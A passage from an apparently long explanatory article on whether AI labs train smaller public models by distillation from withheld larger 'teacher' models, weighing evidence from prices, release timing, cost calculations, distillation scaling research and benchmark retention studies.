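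The striking match means little, because any model that improves on Opus 4.6 and falls short of Mythos Preview has to land somewhere between them, and the theory of distillation gives no reason to expect the halfway point. A better test is whether Opus models began to improve faster once Mythos existed. Anthropic tracks this with an index that combines many tests into one score. In a passage quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, it reports that Opus 4.7 fell on the trend line from before Mythos Preview. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also uses the index to place Opus 4.7 almost exactly on the line, and he attributes Mythos's position above the line to its extra size.

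One commenter replied that distillation from Mythos might have kept Opus on the trend line. That could be true, since progress might otherwise have slowed. But if a sudden jump and an unbroken trend both count as evidence for distillation, the index can't test the idea. Cybersecurity scores can't rule out Mythos as a teacher either, even if they show a wide gap, because Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately held back Opus 4.7's abilities in that area during training. Saraev's theory is compatible with the facts, but it is a guess.

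In August 2026 Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis and lead author of its report on 3.5 Opus, theorised that Anthropic had already trained a "Mythos 2" and was using it to train a "Mythos 3". Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* cites this as an example of the rumours that circulate about unreleased models, and gives no evidence for it. News accounts on social media repeated the claim.

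This too is a guess, judging by what is public. Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it describes as its strongest models yet for cybersecurity, and then the 5.2 versions. None of these is called Mythos 2, and outsiders can't tell whether any of them is the model Patel had in mind. The theory also describes a model that trains its successor, much as Branwen imagined with o1 and o3, and the successor might be just as large. Mythos 2 would be a withheld teacher only if Anthropic released Mythos 3, or some other student, and never released Mythos 2 itself.

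### Price, speed, release order and size

Without direct evidence, people who suspect a hidden teacher usually point to a new model's price, speed and release date, and to the larger models it beats. These observations are real, but each has an ordinary explanation that doesn't require a hidden teacher.

A better model at the same price, or an equally good one at a lower price, suggests that the lab distilled a large model into a small one, but the lab could also have kept the model the same size and trained it better. Opus 4.7 fits the pattern because Anthropic kept Opus 4.6's price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*. Prices for a given level of ability also fall quickly in general. Amodei estimates that improved methods cut the cost of reaching a given level by about four times a year, and notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet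 beat GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of its price. Those models came out 15 months apart, so the general trend would account for a fall of nearly six times, and better hardware or a thinner profit margin could explain the rest.

Prices also reflect business decisions, not only a model's size. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 cost about half as much as Mythos Preview and twice as much as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is stronger than Mythos Preview, so its lower price could mean that it is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. Anthropic may equally have set a high price for a preview that few customers could buy, or found a cheaper way to run a model of the same size.

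Speed is a slightly better guide to size, though faster chips or a mixture-of-experts design can make a very large model quick to run. If Opus 4.7 was running on faster hardware, as Saraev theorizes, its speed is weak evidence of its size.

Good evidence that a model is small would not show how it became capable. In December 2024 Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, and warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of two. SemiAnalysis had estimated 1.76 trillion for GPT-4. Both newer models were better than GPT-4, and Erdil thought that both had probably learned from larger models. He also described an alternative, overtraining, in which a lab trains a small model on far more data than is efficient for its computing budget. This makes training more expensive but every later use cheaper.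 Romero dismissed this alternative, arguing that labs had run out of good new data. Yet Patel and colleagues, on whom he relied for the Anthropic story, cite GPT-4o as an example of an overtrained model.

Releasing a small model without the expected large one, as happened in October 2024, is weak evidence that a lab is holding back a teacher. Large models take longer to train and test, and their failures cost more. Behemoth seems to have been withheld because it was disappointing, and Mythos Preview was withheld because it was dangerous. The gap between releases also doesn't show which model taught the other. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but that timing doesn't establish Mythos as the teacher, and Mythos had itself learned from earlier models.

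The most persuasive sign of a held-back teacher is a small model that beats a large one. But tiers are branding and don't reliably show which company's model is larger. Romero emphasized that Sonnet, Anthropic's middle tier, outperformed GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship, but Erdil estimated that Sonnet was about twice as large. Comparisons within one company are more reliable. Opus 5 matched or beat Fable 5 on many tests only six weeks after Fable's release, although earlier Opus models had sold for half of Fable's price. Still, Anthropic judged Fable stronger overall and found that Opus 5 was far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws.

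A narrow win can be even less informative. Anthropic reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model in its generation, beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test on predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It then struggled to design new sequences from its predictions. Across dozens of tests, a newer small model will often beat older, larger models on a few, particularly where its developer has improved the training data.

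A small model can also come close to a large one that is already on sale. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, both public, scored 167.93 and 169.12 on Anthropic's capability index. If Sonnet 5.5 had a teacher, it could have been Opus 5.5, and the scores give no reason to suspect a stronger, unreleased one. To isolate a teacher's effect, a lab would have to train the same small model with and without the teacher and compare the results. Outsiders can't do this for a teacher they have no access to.

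## Why serve the student and not the teacher?

Labs mostly cite cost as their reason for distilling models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading labs "routinely distill their own models" to give customers smaller, cheaper versions. A lab pays to train a model once but pays to run it on every token that customers send or receive, so a large model is expensive mainly when many people use it.

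In December 2024, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. Price gaps like these are the basis for SemiAnalysis's argument that Anthropic had no economic reason to release Claude 3.5 Opus.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab has already trained a large model and a small one a tenth of its size. It can serve the large model directly, or use it once to write a teaching dataset, train the small model on that, and serve the small model. Assume that:

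- running the large model costs $2 per million tokens, averaged over input and output, and running the small one costs $0.20;
- the teaching dataset contains 1 trillion tokens;
- by the rule of thumb given earlier, training a model costs three times as much per token as running it, or $0.60 per million tokens for the small model;
- customers use 1 trillion tokens a day.

| Cost in the first year | Serve the large model | Teach and serve the small model |
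|---|---|---|
| Writing the dataset | – | $2.0 million |
| Training on the dataset | – | $0.6 million |
| Serving 365 trillion tokens | $730 million | $73 million |
| Total | $730 million | $75.6 million |

The cost of training the large model doesn't appear because the lab has paid it either way. To find the break-even point, let $c$ be the cost of running the large model on one token, $r$ the small model's cost as a fraction of that, and $D$ the size of the dataset. The two options cost the same after $T$ tokens, where

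$$cT = cD + 3rcD + rcT \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = D\,\frac{1+3r}{1-r}$$

With $r$ at 0.1, $T$ is 1.44 times $D$, or 1.44 trillion tokens. The dollar figures cancel out, so $T$ depends only on the size of the dataset and the ratio between the models. At 1 trillion tokens a day, the lab breaks even in about a day and a half. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that Google's model APIs were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute in mid-2026. At that rate, the lab would break even in just over an hour. A company that served only 1 billion tokens a day would need about four years, and both models would be obsolete by then.

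A busy lab would save money with the small model even under much less favourable assumptions. Training the small model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would add $9 million and move the break-even point to 6.4 trillion tokens. If failed runs, experiments and salaries pushed the one-off cost to $100 million, the small model would still be cheaper after eight weeks.

A bigger weakness is that the example counts tokens, while customers want finished tasks, and a weaker model may need more attempts or longer reasoning to finish one. Shao compares two companies' models on a test of coding agents, where Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74% of runs. Flash wrote more tokens and took more steps, but still cost $2.36 per task against $11.84 for Opus. The saving can shrink, though. At high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about 40% more per task than Gemini 3.7 Flash at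 the same price per token.

Serving costs explain why a lab would make the small model the default, but not why it would refuse to sell the large one at all. Suppose the lab in the example offered both, and customers sent 1% of their tokens to the large model. Its yearly serving bill would rise from $73 million to about $80 million, and it could charge those customers ten times as much per token. A lab needs another reason to withhold the large model completely, such as that it is barely better than the small one. This seems to have been the problem with Behemoth. It may also have delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had expected to release in June 2026. Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded internal candidates because they did not improve enough on Flash.

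### When is a teacher worth training?

The example took the large model for granted. A lab that only wants a good small model could skip the teacher and spend all its computing on training the small model in the ordinary way. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when that is the better choice. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts how well a student will do. They then compared distillation with ordinary training for the same amount of computing, which they count roughly as follows:

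$$C \approx \underbrace{3F_S D_S}_{\text{train student}} + \underbrace{\delta_1 F_T D_S}_{\text{run teacher}} + \underbrace{\delta_2\, 3F_T D_T}_{\text{train teacher}}$$

$F_S$ and $F_T$ are the operations needed to run the student and the teacher on one token, and $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the numbers of tokens they train on. Each $\delta$ is 1 if the lab has to count that computation and 0 if it doesn't. The second term is zero if the lab stores the teacher's probabilities and reuses them for many students. The third is zero if the teacher already exists, or if the lab will sell access to it anyway.

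These choices greatly change the compute required. The table applies the formula to a teacher ten times the student's size, with both trained on the same number of tokens.

| Teacher costs that the lab has to count | Total computing, where training the student alone is 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Running the teacher | 4.3 |
| Training the teacher | 11 |
| Both | 14.3 |

In the second row, a lab that did without the teacher could train the same small model on 4.3 times as much data. Distillation has to produce a better model than that longer run would, not just a better one than a run on the same data.

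Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation can produce a better student than ordinary training, but only under two conditions. First, the compute used to train the student must be below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above it, ordinary training catches up, because with enough data a model gets as good as its size allows, and a teacher can't improve it further. Second, the teacher must already exist or have uses beyond a single student. When they counted all the compute used to train the teacher against one student, ordinary training always did better.

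They also looked for the best teacher when all the compute is counted toward a single student. The best teacher was only slightly larger than the student, because running a big teacher over the student's whole training set takes so much compute. Behemoth had 17 times as many active parameters as Maverick. A lab would be unlikely to build a model like that just to produce one small model. It makes sense if the lab meant to sell the large model, as Meta apparently did, planned to teach several students with it, or wanted it for other internal work. Keeping a teacher off the market removes one of the uses that could justify its cost.

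But the experiments cover only part of what labs do. Busbridge and colleagues used soft targets in pretraining, on English web text, with models far smaller than today's largest. In later training, more web text is a poor substitute for a strong teacher's solutions and grades, so a teacher may help more at that stage than these results suggest.

### Chips, speed, safety and copying

Labs may have several motives at once, and they have been much more open about some than others.

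| Motive | Clearest statement from a lab | Does it concern a withheld teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them | Unreleased models, but no mention of teaching |
| Latency | Google wants fast models for long tasks | No, it explains why Google makes small models |
| Awkward to serve | Google has internal models that it may never have meant to serve | Probably, but Google named none |
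| Safety | Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability | An unreleased model, with teaching unconfirmed |
| Preventing copying | None known | – |

**Scarce chips.** At a dinner with reporters in August 2025, shortly after the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said, "We have better models, and we just can't offer them", and blamed a lack of capacity (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). He did not say that these models had taught GPT-5. He also said at the dinner that OpenAI was profitable on inference, meaning running models rather than training them (Willison, 2025). If so, the obstacle was probably the number of chips more than the cost of each token. A model a tenth the size of a large one could produce about ten times as many tokens on the same chips, and 700 million people were using ChatGPT every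 week.

Google was in a similar position a year later. It told investors that it was still short of computing capacity while its API traffic had grown from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute in one quarter. Google has not said that this is why its larger model was late.

A teacher is also easier to run than a product when chips are scarce, because its work can wait until customer demand is low. Customers expect an answer immediately, so a lab must own enough chips for its busiest hour, and many of them sit idle the rest of the time. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that at least one lab uses these idle chips to generate synthetic data at effectively no extra cost. A model that needs too many chips to sell as a product could still generate training data overnight.

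**Latency.** Large models are usually slower, and the delay grows when a task requires a lot of output. As an extreme case, Ege Erdil, quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, estimated that late-2024 hardware could run a model of about 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens a second, for perhaps $3,000 per million output tokens. At 15 tokens a second, a 100,000-token task would take nearly two hours and cost about $300.

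Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, made latency a central argument for Flash in a February 2026 Latent Space interview, *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*. He said people now ask for whole software packages instead of a few lines of code, so models have to generate many more tokens. A teacher that is used only to train other models can be slow, because no user is waiting for its answers. Dean still wanted Google to also offer a slower frontier model for hard reasoning and mathematics.

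Dean said distillation began as a way around a teacher that was too awkward to serve. His team got much better results on a collection of 300 million images by training around 50 specialist models, for categories such as mammals or indoor scenes, and combining them. Serving all of them for every request was impractical, so the team compressed them into one model. Today, he said, the teacher is more often a single much larger model.

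One of the interviewers then asked whether Google was "just sitting on Ultra", its largest tier, and distilling from it. Dean replied that Google has many kinds of models, including internal ones "not necessarily meant to be released or served", and that it can distil from Pro-sized models "as well". He probably meant that some of the internal models are teachers too. This is the closest Google is known to have come to confirming a withheld teacher, but Dean didn't name one, give its size or connect it to a particular Flash model.

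**Safety.** By November 2026, safety concerns extended well beyond Mythos Preview. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and were struggling to make them safe. Some of the people involved were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

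That would produce the arrangement people suspected in 2024, though for a different reason. Mills does not report that these models are training smaller ones. Neither company endorsed the idea. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, while an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" but that the company might hold back even at a cost to itself.

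**Preventing copying.** Outside observers have suggested that labs withhold teachers to stop rivals from copying them, but no lab is known to have said so. *Release tension* (2026), an article about the restricted launches of Mythos Preview and a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.4, argues that the surest way to stop a rival from distilling a model is to deny it access. The article also describes two other commercial benefits. Restricted access lets a lab add customers only as capacity allows, and Mythos Preview's price, five times that of Opus 4.6, suggested that it put a heavy load on Anthropic's chips. Restricted access also stops outside developers from building products on the model, which may push customers towards the lab's own tools. These advantages are plausible, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave them as reasons.

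In their statements about copying, the labs describe remedies other than withholding models. In February 2026, Anthropic listed its countermeasures as detecting suspicious traffic, sharing information with other companies, checking accounts more strictly and making outputs less useful for training. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. A lab that believes such figures has less reason to withhold a model to prevent copying.

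These statements concern models already on sale, so they don't rule out that fear of copying also influenced a decision not to release something. But the labs complain loudly in public about copying, so they would probably not be embarrassed to give it as a reason. They can also protect some of the most useful training material by hiding reasoning traces, while still charging for the answers.

### The pressure to sell

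A lab that withholds its best model gives up the customers who would pay most for it. Understanding AI made this objection to the Claude 3.5 Opus story in December 2024. The newsletter argued that if Anthropic or OpenAI had a dramatically better large model, the company would sell it at whatever price was profitable. OpenAI had just introduced a $200-a-month plan for the strongest version of o1, so it evidently thought some people would pay that much. On this view, the missing models had probably been used to train smaller ones and had also been disappointing.

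Later releases support the argument. Anthropic sells Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus 4.8, OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google has released Gemini 4. All are among the strongest models of their time, and any of them could also teach a smaller model. So labs don't generally withhold models capable of being teachers, even if they have still stronger ones in reserve. When a teacher is good and safe enough to sell, the lab usually offers it at a high price alongside its students.

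Demand for large models also seems unlikely to disappear as small ones improve. According to Dean, each new Flash has matched or beaten the previous Pro for several generations of Google's models. When an interviewer asked whether most people would eventually be content with Flash, Dean said this would be true only if people kept asking for the same things, but in practice they give better models harder work. Google also learns from those harder requests where its models fail, which a lab can't learn from customers if it keeps the model to itself.

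A company that holds back its large model can also fall behind publicly. By September 2026, Google still hadn't released its new Pro, its highest-ranked model was tenth on a widely watched index, and Meta's Alexandr Wang had mocked the company with the words "gemini who?". Training is also a large expense. Altman said that OpenAI would be very profitable if it didn't have to pay for training, and if no customer can use a teacher, sales of other models have to cover its entire training cost.

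## How much of the teacher's capability does the student keep?

A small model can replace a large one only if it does most of what customers wanted from the large one. The obvious check is to divide the student's test score by the teacher's, but this credits the teacher with abilities that the student would have had anyway. A better measure is retention, the share of the teacher's advantage over a stated baseline that the student acquires:

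$$R = \frac{s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{teacher}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Suppose the teacher scores 80, the student scores 70, and the baseline, which is the same small model trained without the teacher, scores 60. The student has 88% of the teacher's score but half of the teacher's 20-point lead over the baseline, so $R$ is 0.5. Labs rarely publish the baseline score, and no lab is known to have published one for the student of a withheld teacher.

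### Scores for teachers and their students

When Meta launched Llama 4, it reported that Maverick scored 80.5% to Behemoth's 82.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and 69.8% to 73.7% on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Maverick scored 43.4% to Behemoth's 49.4%. These gaps are small given that Maverick has a seventeenth of Behemoth's active parameters. But without scores for a Maverick trained without Behemoth, outsiders can't calculate how much capability distillation passed on. Behemoth was also unfinished at the time, and Meta reportedly found it disappointing later, so its weakness may explain the small gaps as much as Maverick's strength does.

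DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 allows a better estimate, although R1 was never withheld. DeepSeek trained the students only on text that R1 had written and did not apply reinforcement learning to them.

| Test (% correct) | 1.5B student | 7B student | 32B student | R1 (671B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.9 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 28.9 | 55.5 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.8 | 49.1 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
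| LiveCodeBench | 16.9 | 37.6 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model behind the largest student in the table with RL instead of distillation from R1. The RL-trained model scored 47.0% on AIME, 40.2% on LiveCodeBench and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. The distilled student closed 78% of the gap between that model and R1 on AIME, 66% on LiveCodeBench and 43% on GPQA Diamond. The distilled student's raw score on GPQA Diamond is 87% of R1's, so comparing raw scores makes the transfer look twice as complete as it was.

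The choice of test matters just as much. The 7B student is 4.5 points behind R1 on MATH-500 but 24 points behind on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Good models get nearly everything right on MATH-500, so a stronger model can't score much higher. Jeff Dean told Latent Space that he prefers tests on which models initially score 10 to 30%, and that a test becomes much less useful once scores reach about 95%.

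Dean also said in that interview that distillation can bring a small model "very close" to the performance of the largest one. He gave no scores, and whether the claim holds depends heavily on which tests he had in mind. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 3 Flash as less capable than Gemini 3 Pro.

Mistral's Ministral 3 family, from January 2026, is the best-documented recent case. The table compares three students with Mistral Small 3.1, the public model used as their teacher in pretraining.

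| Test | What it covers | Teacher (24B) | 14B | 8B | 3B | 3B as share of teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 | 108% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 91.6 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 85.5 | 93% |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 | 88% |
| MMLU | Broad exam questions | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 87% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 | 75% |
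| Natural Questions | Factual search queries | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 | 64% |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 | 45% |

The last column gives raw shares, not retention. The students also had a head start, because Mistral made them by removing whole layers of the teacher and the least important parts of the remaining ones, then using distillation to recover lost performance. The smallest student still lost a little of its teacher's score on school science, a quarter on trivia, and more than half on mathematics with images. All the students used an exact copy of the teacher's image-processing network, so the loss on mathematics with images must come from the parts of the model that interpret that network's output.

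The students beat the teacher on MATH, but the teacher's scores in the table come from its base version, before instruction tuning. *Ministral 3* reports that an instruction-tuned teacher produced students that were much better at mathematics and code but hardly any better at recalling facts. The students may therefore have learned some of their mathematics from a version of the teacher whose scores aren't in the table.

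### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

In 2019, Seyed Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues described the capacity gap in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*. In their experiments with image classifiers, a student's accuracy first rose and then fell as its teacher got bigger. A bigger teacher is more accurate, but a small student may be unable to imitate it. A bigger teacher also tends to be more confident, which makes its soft targets less informative.

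A lab can put a medium-sized network, called a teacher assistant, between a large teacher and a small student. The assistant learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. This can work better than direct teaching because each model has to imitate one only somewhat larger than itself. However, the lab has to train an additional model, and the student can get from the assistant only what the assistant learned.

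A lab can also change the teacher during the student's training. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a teacher that suits the student at the start may be too weak later, and describes methods that begin with a weaker teacher and move to stronger ones. The early teachers can be earlier saved versions of the final teacher, pruned copies of it, or smaller models from the same family. Maverick's training was somewhat similar, because Behemoth was still improving while it taught Maverick.

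Mistral ran into the capacity gap with Ministral 3. In pretraining, the 14B student did better with Mistral Small 3.1 as its teacher than with the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, even though Mistral did not hold compute equal. In later training, the students did better with the stronger teacher. Mistral also built its students in stages, pruning the 14B model to make the 8B one and the 8B model to make the 3B one. Mistral Small 3.1 remained the pretraining teacher at every size, so the intermediate models gave the smaller ones a good starting point but did not act as assistants in Mirzadeh's sense.

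*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) argues that labs should worry less about the capacity gap between teacher and student than earlier experiments suggest. The paper studies students that train on a teacher's written reasoning. Some earlier comparisons kept only the problems that both a weak and a strong teacher could solve, which discarded the strong teacher's extra solutions. They also didn't check whether the students improved at all. When Kajitsuka and colleagues added that check to one set of mathematics experiments, they found that most of the students had got worse.

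They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 points on average, and built each teacher's training set from every problem it had solved. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation reliably helped on 11 of the tasks. Eight of those 11 showed some sign of a capacity gap, with the weaker teacher producing better results for the smallest students. But where the two teachers differed widely in ability, the stronger one produced students that were as good or better. The count of eight is rough, because the test sets had only about 100 questions per task and most results come from a single run.

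The stronger teacher's advantage came mainly from solving more problems, which gave its students more training examples. In the two tasks where it supplied substantially more examples, its advantage largely disappeared when Kajitsuka and colleagues trained both groups of students on the same ones. A withheld teacher may therefore help more by solving problems that a weaker teacher would have to leave out than by explaining things better.

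### Distillation traps

Size is only one reason that distillation fails. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) identifies five "traps" that corrupt what the student learns. The researchers had students of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters write 16 answers to each prompt, and compared the students' probabilities with those of teachers 3 to 19 times larger.

Four of the traps concern the training signal:

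- When a student has to match the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, common words such as "the" swamp the comparison. Both models give these words a small probability even where they make no sense, and the many tiny disagreements add up to more than the few that matter.
- The useful signal is unevenly spread. In mathematics, teacher and student agree on most tokens and differ mainly where the reasoning could branch, so a method that treats all tokens alike wastes much of its effort. In open-ended writing, they disagree several times as much on average, and throughout the text.
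- Scoring only the tokens that the student wrote loses information about the alternatives. In the example about Australia's capital, penalising the student for "Sydney" would pass on nothing about how the teacher rated "purple".
- Reverse KL is very hard to estimate from text that the teacher wrote. The calculation has to correct for how unlikely the student was to write the same text, and over a long answer the correction can become enormous or vanish. Some of the estimates were practically zero, and one was about 100 billion.

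Teachers can also be wrong. On-policy distillation rewards the student for writing text to which the teacher assigns a high probability, which isn't always correct. Zhan and colleagues compared the distillation scores of right and wrong answers by the same student to the same prompt. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, the wrong answer scored higher for 35% and 38% of prompts on two mathematics tests, and for 66% on SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge, which is worse than chance. An 8-billion-parameter teacher did slightly better on SuperGPQA, at 60%, so a larger teacher doesn't necessarily fix the problem.

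These percentages may overstate the teachers' errors. The score adds up penalties over the whole answer, so a short wrong answer can score better than a long correct one partly because of its length. Still, Zhan and colleagues found that adjusting a teacher to stay closer to its student produced better students than ordinary distillation did.

### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

A lab can also avoid a mismatch by making the teachers out of the student. This is the idea behind merging specialists, which many labs did in 2026, and Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, measured how well it works. Their method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, has these steps:

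1. Fine-tune a base model on examples from many fields. The result is the starting student.
2. Make one copy of the student for each field and train it with RL, so that each copy becomes a specialist. Then freeze the specialists.
3. Give the student a prompt from one of the fields and let it write a complete answer.
4. Send the answer to the specialist in that field, which calculates how probable it finds each token.
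5. Make each token in the answer more likely if the specialist rated it higher than the student did, and less likely if the specialist rated it lower.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new prompts from all the fields.

The specialists only have to process the student's answers, without generating their own, and they can do this while the student generates more. Teaching therefore added almost no time in practice.

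Ma and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They measure retention with a normalised score that is 0 for the starting student and 1 for the specialist in each field. The table shows the average score across the tests in each field.

| Field | Starting student | Specialist | Student after one round | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
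| Mathematics | 50.0% | 59.2% | 58.4% | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | 63.4% | 87.0% | 85.9% | 0.95 |
| Software engineering | 35.8% | 51.2% | 50.4% | 0.95 |

The average over the three fields is 0.937, compared with 0.882 for training one model with RL on all the fields at once, 0.824 for ordinary fine-tuning on text written by the specialists, and 0.328 for averaging the specialists' parameters.

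Ma and colleagues then ran a second round, making new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from the improved student. This raised the student's score from 0.937 to 0.986. The scale is still based on the first specialists, so the result does not mean that the student kept 98.6% of the new teachers' ability. The new specialists scored 1.030, so the student closed about half of the gap between its starting score and theirs (0.049 of 0.093).

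The first-round score of 0.937 came from specialists that were the same size as the student and had started out as copies of it, so it doesn't show that a small model can keep 94% of a much larger one's advantage. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model nearly eight times as large and much better at mathematics, the overall score fell to 0.600. That average includes two other fields, which were unaffected. In mathematics, the student finished at 48.6%, slightly worse than before any teaching. When they used the teacher's probabilities for 64 tokens at each position instead of one, training collapsed and the student got under 1% of the competition problems right.

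At the start, the large teacher and the student disagreed about five times as much as the specialist and the student had. The large teacher assigned low probability to most of what the student wrote, so the student received penalties nearly everywhere and little indication of what to write instead. A lab with a very large withheld teacher would face the same difficulty. It might do better to fine-tune the student on the teacher's text first, so that the two write more alike, and then have the teacher grade the student's answers.

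MOPD has also worked on a much bigger model, the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash. The merged student beat its specialists on five of seven tests. It fell short on the other two, instruction following (66.7% versus the specialist's 68.9%) and software engineering (73.4% versus 74.2%).

### What carries over and what gets lost

Format and style are among the easiest things to teach. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, a student trained only on its teachers' text slightly surpassed them at following instructions, with a normalised score of 1.01, but scored only 0.65 in software engineering.

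Reasoning habits also carry over, including unwanted ones. When Mistral added long reasoning traces to the training data of its ordinary chat models, their science and mathematics scores improved, but they also began to second-guess themselves and backtrack in everyday answers. The 3B reasoning model learned to write at length like its teachers but, unlike them, often repeated itself or never stopped. Training it on soft targets reduced the problem. Mistral gives no figures for how common these habits were.

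Students also do well on common, fairly short tasks. The 14B Ministral model got the same score as its teacher on short Python programs, and even the 3B model kept 93% of its teacher's score on school science.

Facts are harder to keep. The 3B model's losses on TriviaQA and Natural Questions probably come more from its size than from distillation, because a small network has less room to store facts. Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, which is slightly larger and was trained on far more data, scored 53.0% on TriviaQA, below Ministral's 59.2%. These tests don't separate rare facts from common ones, so they don't show whether rare facts are lost first, as people often and plausibly assume.

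Problems that a student never solves are harder to teach through on-policy distillation, because the student never writes a correct solution for the teacher to reward. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured how often small students solved mathematics problems in a single attempt, and how many problems they solved at least once in 32 to 48 attempts. Distillation raised every student's single-attempt score, but never above the score that student could already reach with many attempts before distillation. The share of problems that a student could solve at least once usually changed by 10 percentage points or less, though it grew by 10 to 13 points in students that had first trained on the teacher's text. So the method mostly made students reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

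Smaller students also stayed further below their teacher. A stronger teacher can still be a good choice. The study's teacher got 86% of problems right when it reasoned at length and 60% when it did not, so a student that kept a smaller share of the higher score could still end up ahead.

Evidence on long tasks is thinner. The software engineering tasks in the MOPD experiments allowed up to 50 rounds of interaction during training, and the teaching method made a large difference on them, with 0.65 for training on text and 0.95 for on-policy distillation. The lack of practice at recovering from mistakes, described earlier, probably hurts a student more on long tasks. *ActionOPD* (2026), which has the teacher judge whole actions instead of tokens, improved Qwen3 students by an average of 3.3 to 6.9 points over four tests of tool use and similar tasks outside their training. The 8B student did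 better than the 4B one. These gains are measured against the untrained students, so they don't show what share of the teacher's advantage the students kept. No one has measured how much a small student keeps of a far larger teacher's ability to work for hours or days.

### Students that outscore their teachers

A student can surpass its teacher if the lab keeps training it after distillation. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA fine-tuned small models with DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1 with 671 billion parameters, as the teacher, and then trained them with RL. The 14B model outscored its teacher on two versions of LiveCodeBench, by 78.0% to 74.8% and by 74.8% to 73.3%, and the 8B model roughly matched the teacher. RL can produce these gains because it rewards the student for programs that pass their tests, whether or not the teacher would have written them. The results cover only coding,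 and the extra ability came from RL, so they don't show that distillation transferred all of R1's abilities to a model about a fiftieth of its size.

An improved teaching method may sometimes let a student overtake its teacher. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8B student averaged 76.1% on six tests, against 73.8% for its teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the same student reached about 65.7%. The teacher has nearly four times as many parameters in total, but it uses 3 billion of them for each token, while the student uses all 8 billion. The result is therefore weak evidence that a small student could overtake a far larger teacher like Behemoth.

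## How much can a rival learn from a model's outputs?

A rival that trains on a public model's outputs normally sees only finished answers and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. Researchers disagree about how much of the original model's ability a copy can learn from text alone, partly because they have tested copies at different points in training. A copy that looks poor straight after fine-tuning can look quite different after reinforcement learning.

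### Is text too thin a signal?

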